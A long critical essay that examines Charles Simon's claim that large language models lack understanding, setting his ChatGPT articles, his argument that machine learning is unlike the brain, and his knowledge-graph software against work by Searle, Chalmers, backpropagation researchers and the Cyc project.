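# Charles Simon's argument that large language models lack understanding

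## 2018 to 2023: from a robot playing with blocks to the case against ChatGPT

Charles Simon is an American software developer and entrepreneur who argues that today's AI handles words and images without understanding them. Much of his criticism concerns large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT. These neural networks learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Simon thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human can, is inevitable. But he expects it to come from a different design, which borrows from the brain and begins with senses and a body.

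Simon studied electrical engineering and computer science. According to the security news site HSToday, he founded Vectron Graphics, one of the first computer-aided design companies, and later worked at Microsoft. His interest in the brain grew partly out of his work on one of the first digital EEG systems, which record the brain's electrical activity. He set out his conclusions in a book, *Will Computers Revolt?*, which Kirkus Reviews dates to September 2018. A year later he launched a company, FutureAI (2019), to develop AGI around an open-source program called Brain Simulator II. Most of the available information about his career comes from promotional profiles and announcements like these.

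Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. *Language writ large*, a scholarly dialogue with ChatGPT about meaning, holds that people have the capacity to make this connection and that LLMs lack it completely. Simon uses "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and time that a three-year-old has. When he writes that a system does not understand, he means that it cannot relate its words and images to objects, senses, time and cause in a physical world.

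### The three-year-old

Simon made this charge before ChatGPT existed, and he first made it about other kinds of AI. According to Foreword Reviews' *Will Computers Revolt?*, a review for which the publisher paid a fee, he applied it in the book's second edition to AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. He argued that their programming confined them and that general intelligence requires more than any current AI has.

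In a May 2020 interview with AI Time Journal, *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI*, Simon said that AI at the time lacked an understanding that any three-year-old has. He proposed starting with a robot. He argued that no system can grasp that objects exist in reality unless it has several senses and can handle the objects. To plan, it needs an internal model of its surroundings that it can use to predict the results of its actions. Without an environment, it can never learn about the passage of time or about cause and effect. He allowed that the environment could be simulated, so the system must be able to act and observe the results but doesn't need a physical body. His own test subject, "Sallie", was a virtual entity that learned its way through mazes inside a computer.

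By August 2020 Sallie was storing each experience as a triple of situation, action and outcome. In a maze, the situation was a landmark, the action was a turn, and the outcome was the next landmark or the goal. Sallie recorded pushes in the same way. Pushing an object at its centre moves it, while pushing it off-centre also rotates it, and Sallie learned by experiment to steer an object to a chosen place. Simon called this a first step toward comprehending cause and effect.

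Simon thought GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI had introduced that year, had taken no such step. In AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), he said it had "remarkable abilities" but no understanding, and pointed out that it wandered off into tangents. A better model might not wander, and Simon did not say what he would conclude if one didn't. A three-year-old is also an awkward standard. In the same interview he remarked that his Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, already seemed smarter than a three-year-old, and then that most of AI's shortcomings are in things any three-year-old can do. Presumably he had different abilities in mind each time, but then he should have listed them rather than given an age.

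Part of that list appeared in June 2022, when Simon (2022), in *The Future of AI*, described a three-year-old playing with blocks. The child knows that blocks exist in three dimensions, have weight, shape and color, and fall down if stacked too high. The child also understands causality and time, knowing that a tower has to be built before anyone can knock it over. The child will grow into a generally intelligent adult, which no current AI can do.

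Simon blamed the gap on three mistaken assumptions by AI researchers. The first was that the simple problems of intelligence would be easy to solve once they had solved the difficult ones. Simon wrongly called this assumption Moravec's paradox. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests fairly easily but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and mobility, which counts against the assumption. The second was that narrow applications would eventually merge into a general intelligence. Simon replied that such applications do not store information in a form that other applications can use, whereas a child combines sight and speech without effort. The third was that a large enough machine-learning system would become generally intelligent on its own.

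Simon wrote that this last assumption had "proved to be false". As evidence, he said that AI systems cannot deal with "off-script" requests however large their data sets are, and he invited doubters to try a customer service bot. This is weak evidence about an LLM, because GPT-3 does not follow a script as a scripted bot does. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) explain in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that such a network learns to predict hidden parts of sentences and so becomes a complex statistical model of how words and phrases correlate, from which it can generate new text. The failure of systems up to 2022 also could not show that larger ones would fail. Simon did not repeat the script argument when he wrote about ChatGPT the following year.

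### The two ChatGPT articles

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Simon published his first long response, *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023), the following February on the website of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics. His second, *ChatGPT is impressive, but it may slow the emergence of AGI* (2023), appeared in TechTalks in April, shortly after the release of GPT-4. His third, *ChatGPT and Artificial General Intelligence* (Simon, 2023), came out in June and summarized his criticism in its subtitle, "The Illusion of Understanding".

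Simon stated the problem most clearly in the February article, where he wrote that ChatGPT's words exist only in the context of other words and have no tie to the concepts they might represent. His example was a soap bubble. A person knows how one looks, how briefly it lasts, and what it does when it meets another bubble or a solid object, and the words "soap bubble" are a shortcut to all of that. On Simon's account, ChatGPT has the words but not the knowledge. Some things, such as a painting or a piece of music, cannot be described in words at all.

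From this Simon derived what an AGI would need. It must understand that physical objects exist in a physical environment and that words can represent them. It must have several senses, because much of what people know about objects is their texture, smell or taste, and it needs a data structure that can record relationships between different types of data. It must keep a mental model of its surroundings with itself at the center, because in his view a system that has never had a point of view cannot understand what one is. It must perceive time, so that it can connect what it does now with what happens later. It must also have imagination, by which he means the ability to consider several possible actions, evaluate the likely outcome of each, and choose the best. He said that the list was incomplete and that nothing on it was impossible to build.

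The order of construction matters to him as much as the list. Most developers would start with a text system and add images, planning and the rest. Simon would start with the data structure and algorithms suited to many kinds of information, give the system the vision and decision-making of an autonomous robot, and then extend it to language. He called the usual order "a daunting prospect", which is an engineer's judgment about difficulty. Neither article supports it with an experiment or a comparison of systems. His confidence rested partly on the human brain, which does all of this on about 12 watts, and partly on an estimate from the genome that the core program could be quite small.

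Simon called ChatGPT a major advance but argued that it delays AGI, because its success keeps researchers relying on ever bigger data sets and next-word prediction when they should be working on the design he recommends. In February he had illustrated this with self-driving cars. Computer vision alone was not safe enough, so manufacturers added radar, lidar and ultrasound. The cars improved, and solving the underlying problem of vision became less of a priority. The analogy is reasonable, but it shows only how a delay could happen. Simon gave no evidence that work on robots and world models shrank as language models grew, which he would need to show that a delay has happened.

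He allowed that separate systems might combine into a general one. If developers built today's AI systems on a common data structure, he wrote, they could interact and gradually form the broader context that understanding requires. This fits his 2022 complaint, since narrow applications had remained separate because they lacked a shared way to store knowledge.

Both articles contain a good deal of praise, and the April one opens with it. Simon found ChatGPT "simply outstanding" as a resource for programmers, especially compared with searching the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It summarizes the available solutions, supplies sample code in the programmer's chosen language and refines the answer on request. He saw that its errors matter less in programming than elsewhere, because a programmer can compile the code and know within seconds whether it works. Someone with a health question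 may get an uncited answer from dubious sources and will need much longer to check it.

Two of Simon's remarks on GPT-4 in TechTalks can be checked directly. He wrote that it is not very good at working backwards from a desired solution to the steps that would achieve it. Programmers face this problem constantly, when they must find a procedure that gets from a given data set to a required result. GPT-4 will probably find and adapt a suitable algorithm if one already exists in its training data, but Simon wrote that nobody should expect GPT to define a new one.

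He reported no trials for either claim. He said he had drawn portions of the article from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, but he did not mark which portions, so it is unclear how far these are his own observations. The claim about new algorithms is also imprecise, since many new algorithms adapt old ones. Still, a model that produced an algorithm better than any published one would refute the claim however it is interpreted. That makes it more useful than the general charge, which no output could refute.

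### From manipulating symbols to lacking understanding

In both articles Simon observes that ChatGPT manipulates symbols and concludes that it does not know what they mean. The best-known defense of that step is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions to send back correct answers, and they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

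The most common objection is the systems reply. On this view, the man is only the processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, instructions, database and working notes. Searle answered that he could memorize all of this, walk outdoors, converse in Chinese and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block held that the result would resemble two persons in one head, so the ignorance of one would not be evidence about the other. Paul and Patricia Churchland made the related point that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does. If they are right, Simon's step fails as it stands, because even if no operation inside ChatGPT involves any grasp of meaning, it remains an open question whether ChatGPT as a whole understands.

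Simon could not rely on Searle's argument in any case, because it implies that his own robot would not understand anything either. In what is called the robot reply, some critics concede that a computer shut in a room cannot understand, but propose giving it cameras, microphones, wheels and arms so that it can learn as a child does. Moravec endorsed a version of this reply, and it is very nearly Simon's program. Searle rejected it. He argued that if the man in the room also received a ticker tape of digits that, unknown to him, came from a video camera, he would have more symbols to process but still would not know what any of them meant. Searle dismissed a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the brain on similar grounds.

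His position also undermines Simon's claim in INFORMS that the only argument against eventual AGI is a belief in some "magic" in the mind that physical systems cannot reproduce. Searle believed in no such magic. He held that brains are machines that think, but that running a program is not enough to make something think.

Simon's case therefore has to rest mainly on grounding. Here too, others agree with him. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly, but still could not pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this example assumes what it should prove, that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has no object to point at. People know what a postage stamp is without having surveyed every possible stamp,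 which might be made of glass or be too small to see, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text carries many such relations, since people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what one looks like, but deny that it lacks all of it.

Simon is closer to this view than he seems to notice. In 2020 he described the knowledge store in his own software as a set of links between items, where the system learns everything in the context of everything else, and he called such context a basis of true understanding. If links between items can amount to understanding in his software, he can't show that ChatGPT lacks understanding by pointing out that its words exist in the context of other words. His complaint has to be the narrower one that ChatGPT has only words to link.

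*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) considers a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses. Chalmers argues that it could do arithmetic, think about itself, and possess concepts such as *object* and *cause*. With language, it could also learn about water or Barack Obama from what others tell it. It could not fully possess the concept *red* or concepts of bodily action, and perhaps not concepts of space. Chalmers does not claim that LLMs think, only that a lack of senses does not show that they cannot.

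Chalmers's argument partly supports Simon. A text-only system would miss the look and feel of a soap bubble, but it might well know that bubbles burst and why. Simon also conceded in 2022 that once an artificial entity has learned to understand, it may be possible to remove its sensory equipment. Its understanding would then reside in what it has stored, which raises the question of whether text could have supplied some of it. As further evidence, Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 scored about the same on standardized tests such as law school exams. This suggests that bookish tasks don't require senses, but such exams test little knowledge of physical objects like bubbles or blocks.

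Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which is embodied and comes with experience. Lin holds that LLMs have substantial functional understanding but no human-like understanding. Simon's arguments bear on the human-like kind, but he concludes that LLMs have no understanding of either kind.

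### A charge without a test

Simon's position was a common one in 2022 and 2023, when researchers were divided over whether language models could understand. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked specialists in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Simon shared the view of the 49%, and wrote in June 2022 that purely text-based systems cannot understand, no matter how large they are. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took the same side, arguing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

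Mitchell and Krakauer also supply better evidence for an "illusion of understanding" than Simon did. An earlier language model called BERT came close to human performance on a test in which it had to choose the statement that fitted a short argument. Researchers then found that certain words, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they removed those cues from the test, BERT did no better than random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that other benchmarks contain similar cues that nobody has found, and that for very large models any test might.

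If that is so, a critic who says the understanding is unreal needs a way to tell real understanding from apparent understanding, and Simon does not provide one. In INFORMS he reviewed the tests others had proposed for AGI and found them all inadequate. The Turing test requires a machine to pass for human in conversation, so ChatGPT could pass only by lying about its abilities. Other tests require a robot to make coffee, complete a college course or assemble flat-pack furniture, and some plainly intelligent people would fail them for physical or cultural reasons. He predicted that people would keep arguing for perhaps a decade after credible experts first declared that AGI had arrived.

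Simon did cite ChatGPT's "own admission" that it is not an AGI, which it gave when he asked. But if ChatGPT only manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean, its denial is no better as evidence than a claim to be one would have been. Simon raised a more promising idea in passing when he complained that none of the proposed tests includes the question "what will happen next?", which most children are good at answering. A tester could easily turn this into a test by describing a tower of blocks and a push, varying the details so that no memorized answer would work, and comparing the replies with a child's. Simon did not take the idea further, and he named no result that would persuade him a language model had understood.

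## 2022: the argument that machine learning does not work like a brain

In the months before ChatGPT appeared, Simon made a separate case against machine learning that does not depend on how well any system performs. He set it out in *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain*, a series of nine articles that KDnuggets, a data science website, published between April and November 2022. He had sketched it in *The search for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2021). He argues that biological neurons could not run the algorithms of machine learning, so the brain must produce intelligence in some other way, and AGI will need other algorithms too. He is largely right about the neurons, but his conclusion about AGI is much weaker.

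### Speed, timing and addition

Simon compares the perceptron with the spiking neuron. The perceptron, his word for the artificial neuron of machine learning, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a function of the sum. The spiking neuron, a model of a biological neuron, builds up charge from its inputs and emits a brief pulse, or spike, when the charge reaches a threshold. In both, inputs arrive through synapses, and a synapse's weight determines how much effect its input has.

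Part One of the series is about speed. A neuron can fire at most about 250 times a second, or once every 4 milliseconds, while transistors are many millions of times faster. If a neuron needs ten spikes to convey a value, each value takes 40 milliseconds, and a signal takes nearly half a second to cross ten layers. Learning would also be slow. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains 60,000 images. At one image a second, a brain would need over 16 hours to see each one once. Simon suggests that a person could learn the same symbols in ten minutes.

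But that person has had a lot of practice at seeing. When a host of the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning pointed out that a baby trains for years, Simon agreed, then described software shortcuts that could save an AGI the time. At Simon's rate of one image a second, a child awake for twelve hours a day takes in more than 47 million images by age three. A fairer comparison would be between the child and a system that has also already learned a great deal.

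LLMs are systems of this kind, and can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. OpenAI had reported this ability in GPT-3 two years before the series. On the podcast, Simon gave an example of learning that he thought was too fast for machine learning. If you tell someone that "foo" is a color and then ask for a list of colors, they can include "foo". An LLM can do this easily within a conversation. Simon's example does show a difference in how long the learning lasts, because an LLM loses the new fact once the conversation is no longer part of its input, whereas a person may remember it for years.

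His second example, in Part Two, concerns timing. A neuron with a threshold of 1 has two inputs, weighted .5 and -.5, and each input fires at half the maximum rate. If the inputs alternate, the charge rises to .5, falls back to 0 and rises to .5 again, so the neuron never fires. If two positive spikes arrive before the two negative ones, the charge reaches 1 and the neuron fires. A perceptron receives only the firing rates, so it computes .5 × .5 + .5 × -.5 = 0 in both cases. In Part Seven, Simon describes a use for this sensitivity to order. People can tell where a sound comes from when it reaches one ear as little as 10 microseconds before the other, and a neuron that fires only if the positive input arrives first could detect that difference.

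The example is correct for single units, but a network of perceptrons can also respond to the order of spikes if it receives them moment by moment and not as an average. Simon accepted the general point on the podcast, where he said that perceptrons and neurons are each "functionally complete", meaning that enough of either can form any digital circuit. Matching neurons may take a lot of perceptrons, however. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), a deep network needs between five and eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Halilovic, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* (2026), reports that each neuron can do several computations at once in its many branches. Real neurons may differ from perceptrons even more than Simon's model of them does, but this affects how many artificial units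 a task requires, not whether they can do it at all.

The third example, in Part Five, is addition. After a spike, a neuron goes through a refractory period of about 4 ms in which it cannot fire again and inputs have no effect. If one input represents .6 by firing 6 times in 40 ms, and another represents .1 by firing once, the receiving neuron should fire 7 times. But firing 6 times makes it refractory for 24 of the 40 ms, so there is a 60% chance that the extra spike has no effect. If the 6 spikes are evenly spaced, they come 6.7 ms apart, and an extra spike that does make the neuron fire also makes it miss the next regular one, so it still fires only 6 times. With randomly timed spikes, the neuron occasionally fires 7 times. Over 400 ms it adds small numbers reasonably well, but Simon considers that too slow to be useful.

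The neuron in this example fires unusually fast. Six spikes in 40 ms is 150 a second, whereas Simon calculates in Part Eight that neurons fire on average once every two seconds. He rightly adds that neurons for sight and hearing must fire much more often. Still, the problem arises because one neuron does all the adding. If a hundred neurons share the work, each needs to fire only occasionally, few spikes fall in a refractory period, and the number of neurons that fire together can represent the sum.

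Simon acknowledges this method in Part Four, where he writes that a cluster of neurons can represent any number of values in a single firing time and that the sense of touch works this way. This also undermines his half-second estimate for ten layers, which assumed that each layer must wait 40 ms. He objects that the method would need too many neurons, since an image of 1,000 by 1,000 points in 1,000 possible colors would take a billion and the human visual cortex has 140 million. But this assumes that the brain keeps a separate reading, with 1,000 levels, for every point in the image, and he gives no reason to think that it does.

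### Loops and synapses

Backpropagation is the standard training method for neural networks. It works back from the error in the output to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect that error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In Part Three Simon argues that this depends on orderly layers, each feeding only the next. The brain has a tangle of connections, many of which loop back. Once a network has loops, its output depends on its internal state as well as its input, so the relation between weights and error keeps shifting. Simon concludes that backpropagation breaks down because it has no way of "knowing" the internal state.

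Simon is wrong that loops defeat backpropagation. Engineers had solved this problem long before 2022 with a method called backpropagation through time. They treat each moment as a separate copy of the network with the same weights, so a connection that loops back becomes one that runs forward to the next copy. The computer records the state of each copy, and ordinary backpropagation works its way back along the chain of copies. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes backpropagation as a way to compute gradients efficiently on "arbitrary computational graphs", which include such chains. A brain probably could not store its past activity and run through it backwards, so Simon may be right that brains do not train their loops this way.

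He has better support for the idea that loops are useful. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar et al. (2026) studied deep networks in which later stages adjust the sensitivity of earlier ones. The feedback changed how otherwise identical networks combined sight and sound. A network with connections based on the human brain showed a flexible bias toward vision, similar to people's.

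In Part Six, Simon says the only mechanism he considers certain to change a synapse's weight is Hebbian learning, in which the synapse grows stronger if the source neuron fires shortly before the target and weaker if it fires shortly after. Setting a synapse to one of 256 values, the range of a single byte, might take 256 pairs of spikes, or about a second at 4 ms per pair. The measurements also show a lot of scatter, and every later use of the synapse would change its weight. Simon concludes that a synapse stores a single bit, and that its exact weight reflects how easily the brain will forget that bit. A burst of perhaps five spikes would then be enough to learn something.

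Synapses can all change at once, so taking a second is less of a problem for them than for the computer in Simon's comparison, which writes to its memory one byte at a time. Backpropagation also does not need to write a finished value into any synapse, because it makes many small changes that have to be right only on average. Hebbian learning may not be the brain's only learning mechanism. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a newly discovered one that works over several seconds, too long for the "near-concurrent firing" that Simon thought necessary. It does fit his view that brains can learn from very few experiences.

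### Does the brain use something like backpropagation?

Simon pictures backpropagation as a little man on the sidelines who compares the network's output with the desired output and dictates new weights. He argues that a brain has no equivalent, and that it cannot look up the weight of a synapse or make two chosen neurons fire to strengthen the connection between them. In the last article, *The Inescapable Conclusion*, he calls this the biggest problem with the idea that machine learning is like a brain.

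Many researchers agree with him about backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, calls it "famously biologically implausible" and gives four reasons. The algorithm needs exact gradients. It sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, although synapses generally work in one direction. The error it computes at each layer depends on the output of the whole network. It also separates training from use, which brains are unlikely to do.

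The brain might still use an approximation of backpropagation that avoids these problems. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that error signals can train several layers even when they travel back through random weights, so the backward weights need not match the forward ones. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reviewed models in which each synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, much as in Hebbian learning, and which learned as efficiently as artificial networks. A 2020 review by Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others, *Backpropagation and the Brain*, proposed that feedback connections change neurons' activity, and that each neuron could use the difference as its error signal (summarized in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature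 Paper Revisits Backpropagation*).

All of this had been published when Simon wrote that "as far as we know" no mechanism could set specific synapses to specific weights. He mentioned "some theoretical approaches" without discussing them. In his defense, they were only theories, and nobody had observed such error signals at work in a brain.

A team led by Mark Harnett at MIT has since found some. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026 that the researchers connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a display the mouse could see. The mouse earned a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less. Mice learned to do this within a week. The two groups of neurons received opposite error signals at their dendrites, the branches that take in signals from other cells. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn.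 *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, the team's preprint, adds that the brain does not need separate phases for acting and learning, because the signals arrive at a separate part of the cell.

This is close to what Simon thought impossible. Backpropagation gives each neuron its own error signal, and the change to each synapse is determined by that signal and the activity coming in. Simon's little man would have to reach every neuron, but he wouldn't have to set every weight. The experiment does not show how the brain calculates the signals, or whether they work across many layers. Harnett lists how similar the cortex is to backpropagation as an open question.

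Theorists have several proposals. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortex with separate neurons for errors, connected in the irregular way that anatomists have found in macaques. It learns continuously from local signals and performs about as well as artificial networks. However, its neurons communicate by firing rates, and Simon denies that rates can carry precise values. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a method that works with spikes. It uses random fluctuations in the neurons' activity, which Simon treats as an obstacle, to bring distant synapses into line with each other. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the only adequate existing theory is a different one, in which the cortex learns from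 errors in its predictions. Nobody yet knows which theory, if any, is right, but Simon can no longer treat the matter as closed.

### A program of 7.5 MB

Simon added an argument about size in his INFORMS article of February 2023. The human genome, which defines the initial structure of the brain, contains about 750 MB of information. Perhaps 1% or 10% of it defines the neocortex, the part that people think with, though Simon acknowledged that he was guessing the percentage. At 1%, a complete AGI program might need only 7.5 MB, which a research team could write in a few years if anyone knew what to write.

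The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made a similar estimate, of 25 million bytes for the brain. The biologist PZ Myers attacked it on Gizmodo in 2010, writing that the genome holds molecular tools that make cells respond to their surroundings, not a design for the brain, which takes shape as the cells interact. In a second article, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), he compared the genome to a seed of information to which later processes add more. A programmer who copied only the genome's share would still have to supply whatever chemistry and development contribute. Simon partly concedes this when he writes that the structure of any part of the body depends largely on its chemistry.

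The genome also leaves out everything that a brain learns. In Part Three Simon estimated that the synapses of the neocortex would fill 160 terabytes at one byte each, about 21 million times as much as his program. He thinks most of them are near zero and waiting for use, and he accepts that experience fills them in, so the 7.5 MB describes a newborn at best. Similarly, the code that defines and trains an LLM is short, and the weights it learns take up nearly all the space. The small genome therefore gives no reason to prefer Simon's design. *Backpropagation and the Brain* even used it to support the opposite view, arguing that since thousands of genes have to provide for trillions of synapses, evolution would probably have favored something close to the gradients that backpropagation computes.

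### From "unlike a brain" to "cannot understand"

Even if Simon is right about every difference, it would not follow that machine learning cannot produce understanding. Most of his examples show that neurons are too slow, noisy or imprecise to run machine learning, but computers do not have these limits. To show that a computer running machine learning cannot do what a brain does, he would have to name something that understanding requires and that no number of perceptrons can provide. The capacities he listed in his ChatGPT articles are an attempt at this, but the series does not connect them to spikes, refractory periods or synapse weights.

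*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to skeptics about AGI, argues that the goal is to build something "functionally equivalent" to the brain, which does not require recreating one. Simon relies on the same principle in his own work. On the podcast he said that the brain probably uses tens of millions of neurons for depth perception, and that a programmer can replace them with two or three lines of trigonometry. He added that the robot maker Boston Dynamics uses a couple of microprocessors to do what the 56 billion neurons of the cerebellum do for movement. If trigonometry can replace neurons in vision, Simon needs a reason why machine learning could not replace them in understanding. He made a much more modest claim than the one in the series, saying that neural networks might reach general intelligence but that the graph of linked knowledge he was building would be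 far more efficient.

Neuroscientists are similarly divided. In *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all" and that AI systems understand nothing. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris accepts the difference and thinks researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence". The article also describes how Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT found that artificial networks and human brains process sentences in similar ways. If that is right, two systems can share some ways of handling language even if nearly all their components differ.

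Simon's best answer is that the brain is the only known example of general intelligence. Part One says the brain "already implements general intelligence", and the 2021 article adds that four decades of AI experiments had not produced any. This is a sensible argument for studying the brain, but a single example can't show which of its features matter for intelligence. The brain has spikes, loops and, if Simon is right, a graph-like store of knowledge, but it is also slow, wet and made of cells. Simon keeps some of these features and drops others.

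The brain may also no longer be the only example of general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents an argument that today's AI already counts as generally intelligent, made by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science. They hold that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and that any exact threshold between the two is arbitrary. Simon would no doubt reply that these systems do not understand anything. But his comparison with the brain was supposed to establish that, so he would need other evidence for it.

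## 2024 to 2026: Simon's knowledge graph and the progress of language models

Simon's case would be much stronger if he had designed a system that does something language models cannot. He has been trying to build one for years. In April 2024 he launched the Future AI Society, an online-only non-profit that develops open-source software meant to give AI common sense. Its launch announcement presented Brain Simulator III (Future AI Society, 2024). The program is built around the Universal Knowledge Store (UKS), a graph of linked concepts that Simon had been describing since 2020. Much of the code came from his company's earlier commercial work. In *BrainSim3*, a note to prospective contributors, Simon labeled an early version "pre-alpha" and said that Sallie, his maze-running virtual entity, had not yet been moved over.

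### How the graph works

In the UKS every concept is a node, and every fact is a link with a source, a type and a target. "Fido is a dog" is a link of type "is-a" from Fido to dog. Another link records that dogs have four legs. The software doesn't need to store Fido's four legs separately, because when a user asks about Fido, it follows the is-a link to dog and includes what it finds there in the answer. Tripper, a dog with three legs, has its own link that overrides the general rule.

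This saves a lot of space. If a graph holds 1,000 dogs and 50 facts that are true of dogs in general, storing every fact for every dog would take 50,000 links. Inheritance needs only 50 links for the facts, 1,000 to identify the dogs, and a few more for exceptions like Tripper. Simon thinks people work the same way. In a video transcribed in InfoCaptor's *From Dogs to Consciousness*, he says that someone who learns that dogs typically have 18 toes will immediately assume that Fido has 18.

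Some facts hold only under certain conditions, so the UKS can also connect one link to another, making "Fido plays outside" depend on "the weather is sunny". The Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought* describes the program's successor, in which nodes and links are both called "Thoughts". The new program adds ordered sequences, such as spellings and series of actions, and records of single events. The developers intend it to store sounds, words, images and actions in the same graph and to learn which actions lead to which outcomes, as Sallie did with her triples.

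Small programs called agents reorganize the graph. If Fido, Rover and Spot all have tails, an agent moves that attribute up to the "dog" category, so a newly added dog, Rex, has a tail too. Another agent might detect that guitars, violins and ukuleles share strings, necks and tuning pegs, and create a class for them before anyone supplies the name "stringed instruments". Other agents delete information that has gone unused.

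The UKS would use these agents to learn general rules from examples, but Simon's account leaves out the hard part, which is deciding which shared attributes are worth generalizing. If Fido, Rover and Spot all live in Boston, the same procedure would produce the rule that dogs live in Boston. Exceptions are also harder to handle than the Tripper example suggests. In a problem that AI researchers call the Nixon diamond, Richard Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. Neither class is more specific than the other, so the rule used for Tripper's legs can't determine whether Nixon is a pacifist. The society says its software can handle conflicting information, but its worked examples have only one line of inheritance.

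### Links to the senses

According to the Future AI Society, a Thought has no meaning by itself and gets its meaning only from its links to other Thoughts. Simon had criticized ChatGPT for much the same thing. His answer is that some of the links in his graph lead to the senses. *Enhanced Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a summary of his approach, describes how this works for speech. Detectors pick out the phonemes in a sound wave, and the right phonemes in the right order activate the node for a word. That node links to a separate node for the word's meaning, because most words have several meanings. An apple also links to visual properties: red, round and shiny.

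The answer is reasonable in principle, but the Fido example doesn't use it. A user types in the facts, so "fur" links to "dog" and "Fido" but not to anything anyone has seen or touched. The work on vision was still at an early stage in September 2025. *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* (2025), an article written in Simon's voice, reports that the developers were working with the MNIST handwritten digits. Their goal was to turn a photo of a cat on a chair into links such as "the cat is on the chair". Digits are an odd starting point for someone whose standard is a child playing with blocks, because they are flat symbols and, unlike blocks, have no weight or far side.

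Language models that accept images could already describe a photo of a cat on a chair, using learned connections between words and image features. If such a connection is enough to ground a word in the UKS, Simon needs to explain why it isn't enough in a language model. He could argue that the UKS puts everything in one structure, whereas others build separate models for language, vision and robotics. But many recent models process text and images in the same network.

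The developers also planned to use LLMs to translate everyday English into links and to generate hundreds of facts about any concept for the graph. This is a sensible use of LLMs, but it is hard to reconcile with Simon's view of them. To turn "the dog chased the ball because it was rolling" into links, a program has to work out that "it" means the ball. Most people would call that part of understanding the sentence, and the plan leaves it to the LLM. The generated facts would also come from text alone. If a graph full of them understands dogs, text can supply a good deal of understanding. If it doesn't, the graph still needs sensory input, which adding more facts won't provide.

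### Earlier graphs and Cyc

Inheritance with exceptions is an old idea. In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian described a network in which a canary inherited wings from "bird" and skin from "animal", while an ostrich carried the exception that it cannot fly. They found that people took longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that a canary can sing, as if they had to climb the hierarchy. This supports Simon's picture of memory, but later experiments complicated that picture by showing that people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that a dog is a mammal, even though "mammal" should be closer to "dog" in the hierarchy.

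The most ambitious attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which began in 1984. Its builders entered everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language. Like the UKS, Cyc lets concepts inherit from one another, as Northwestern University's *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* explains. Its users can also define new types of relationship. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), which set out a research program for the US defense agency DARPA, credits Cyc with covering large areas of common sense after 35 years of work. It also reports that Cyc suffers from the brittleness of symbolic logic, meaning such systems tend to fail abruptly when a situation doesn't fit what their builders wrote down.

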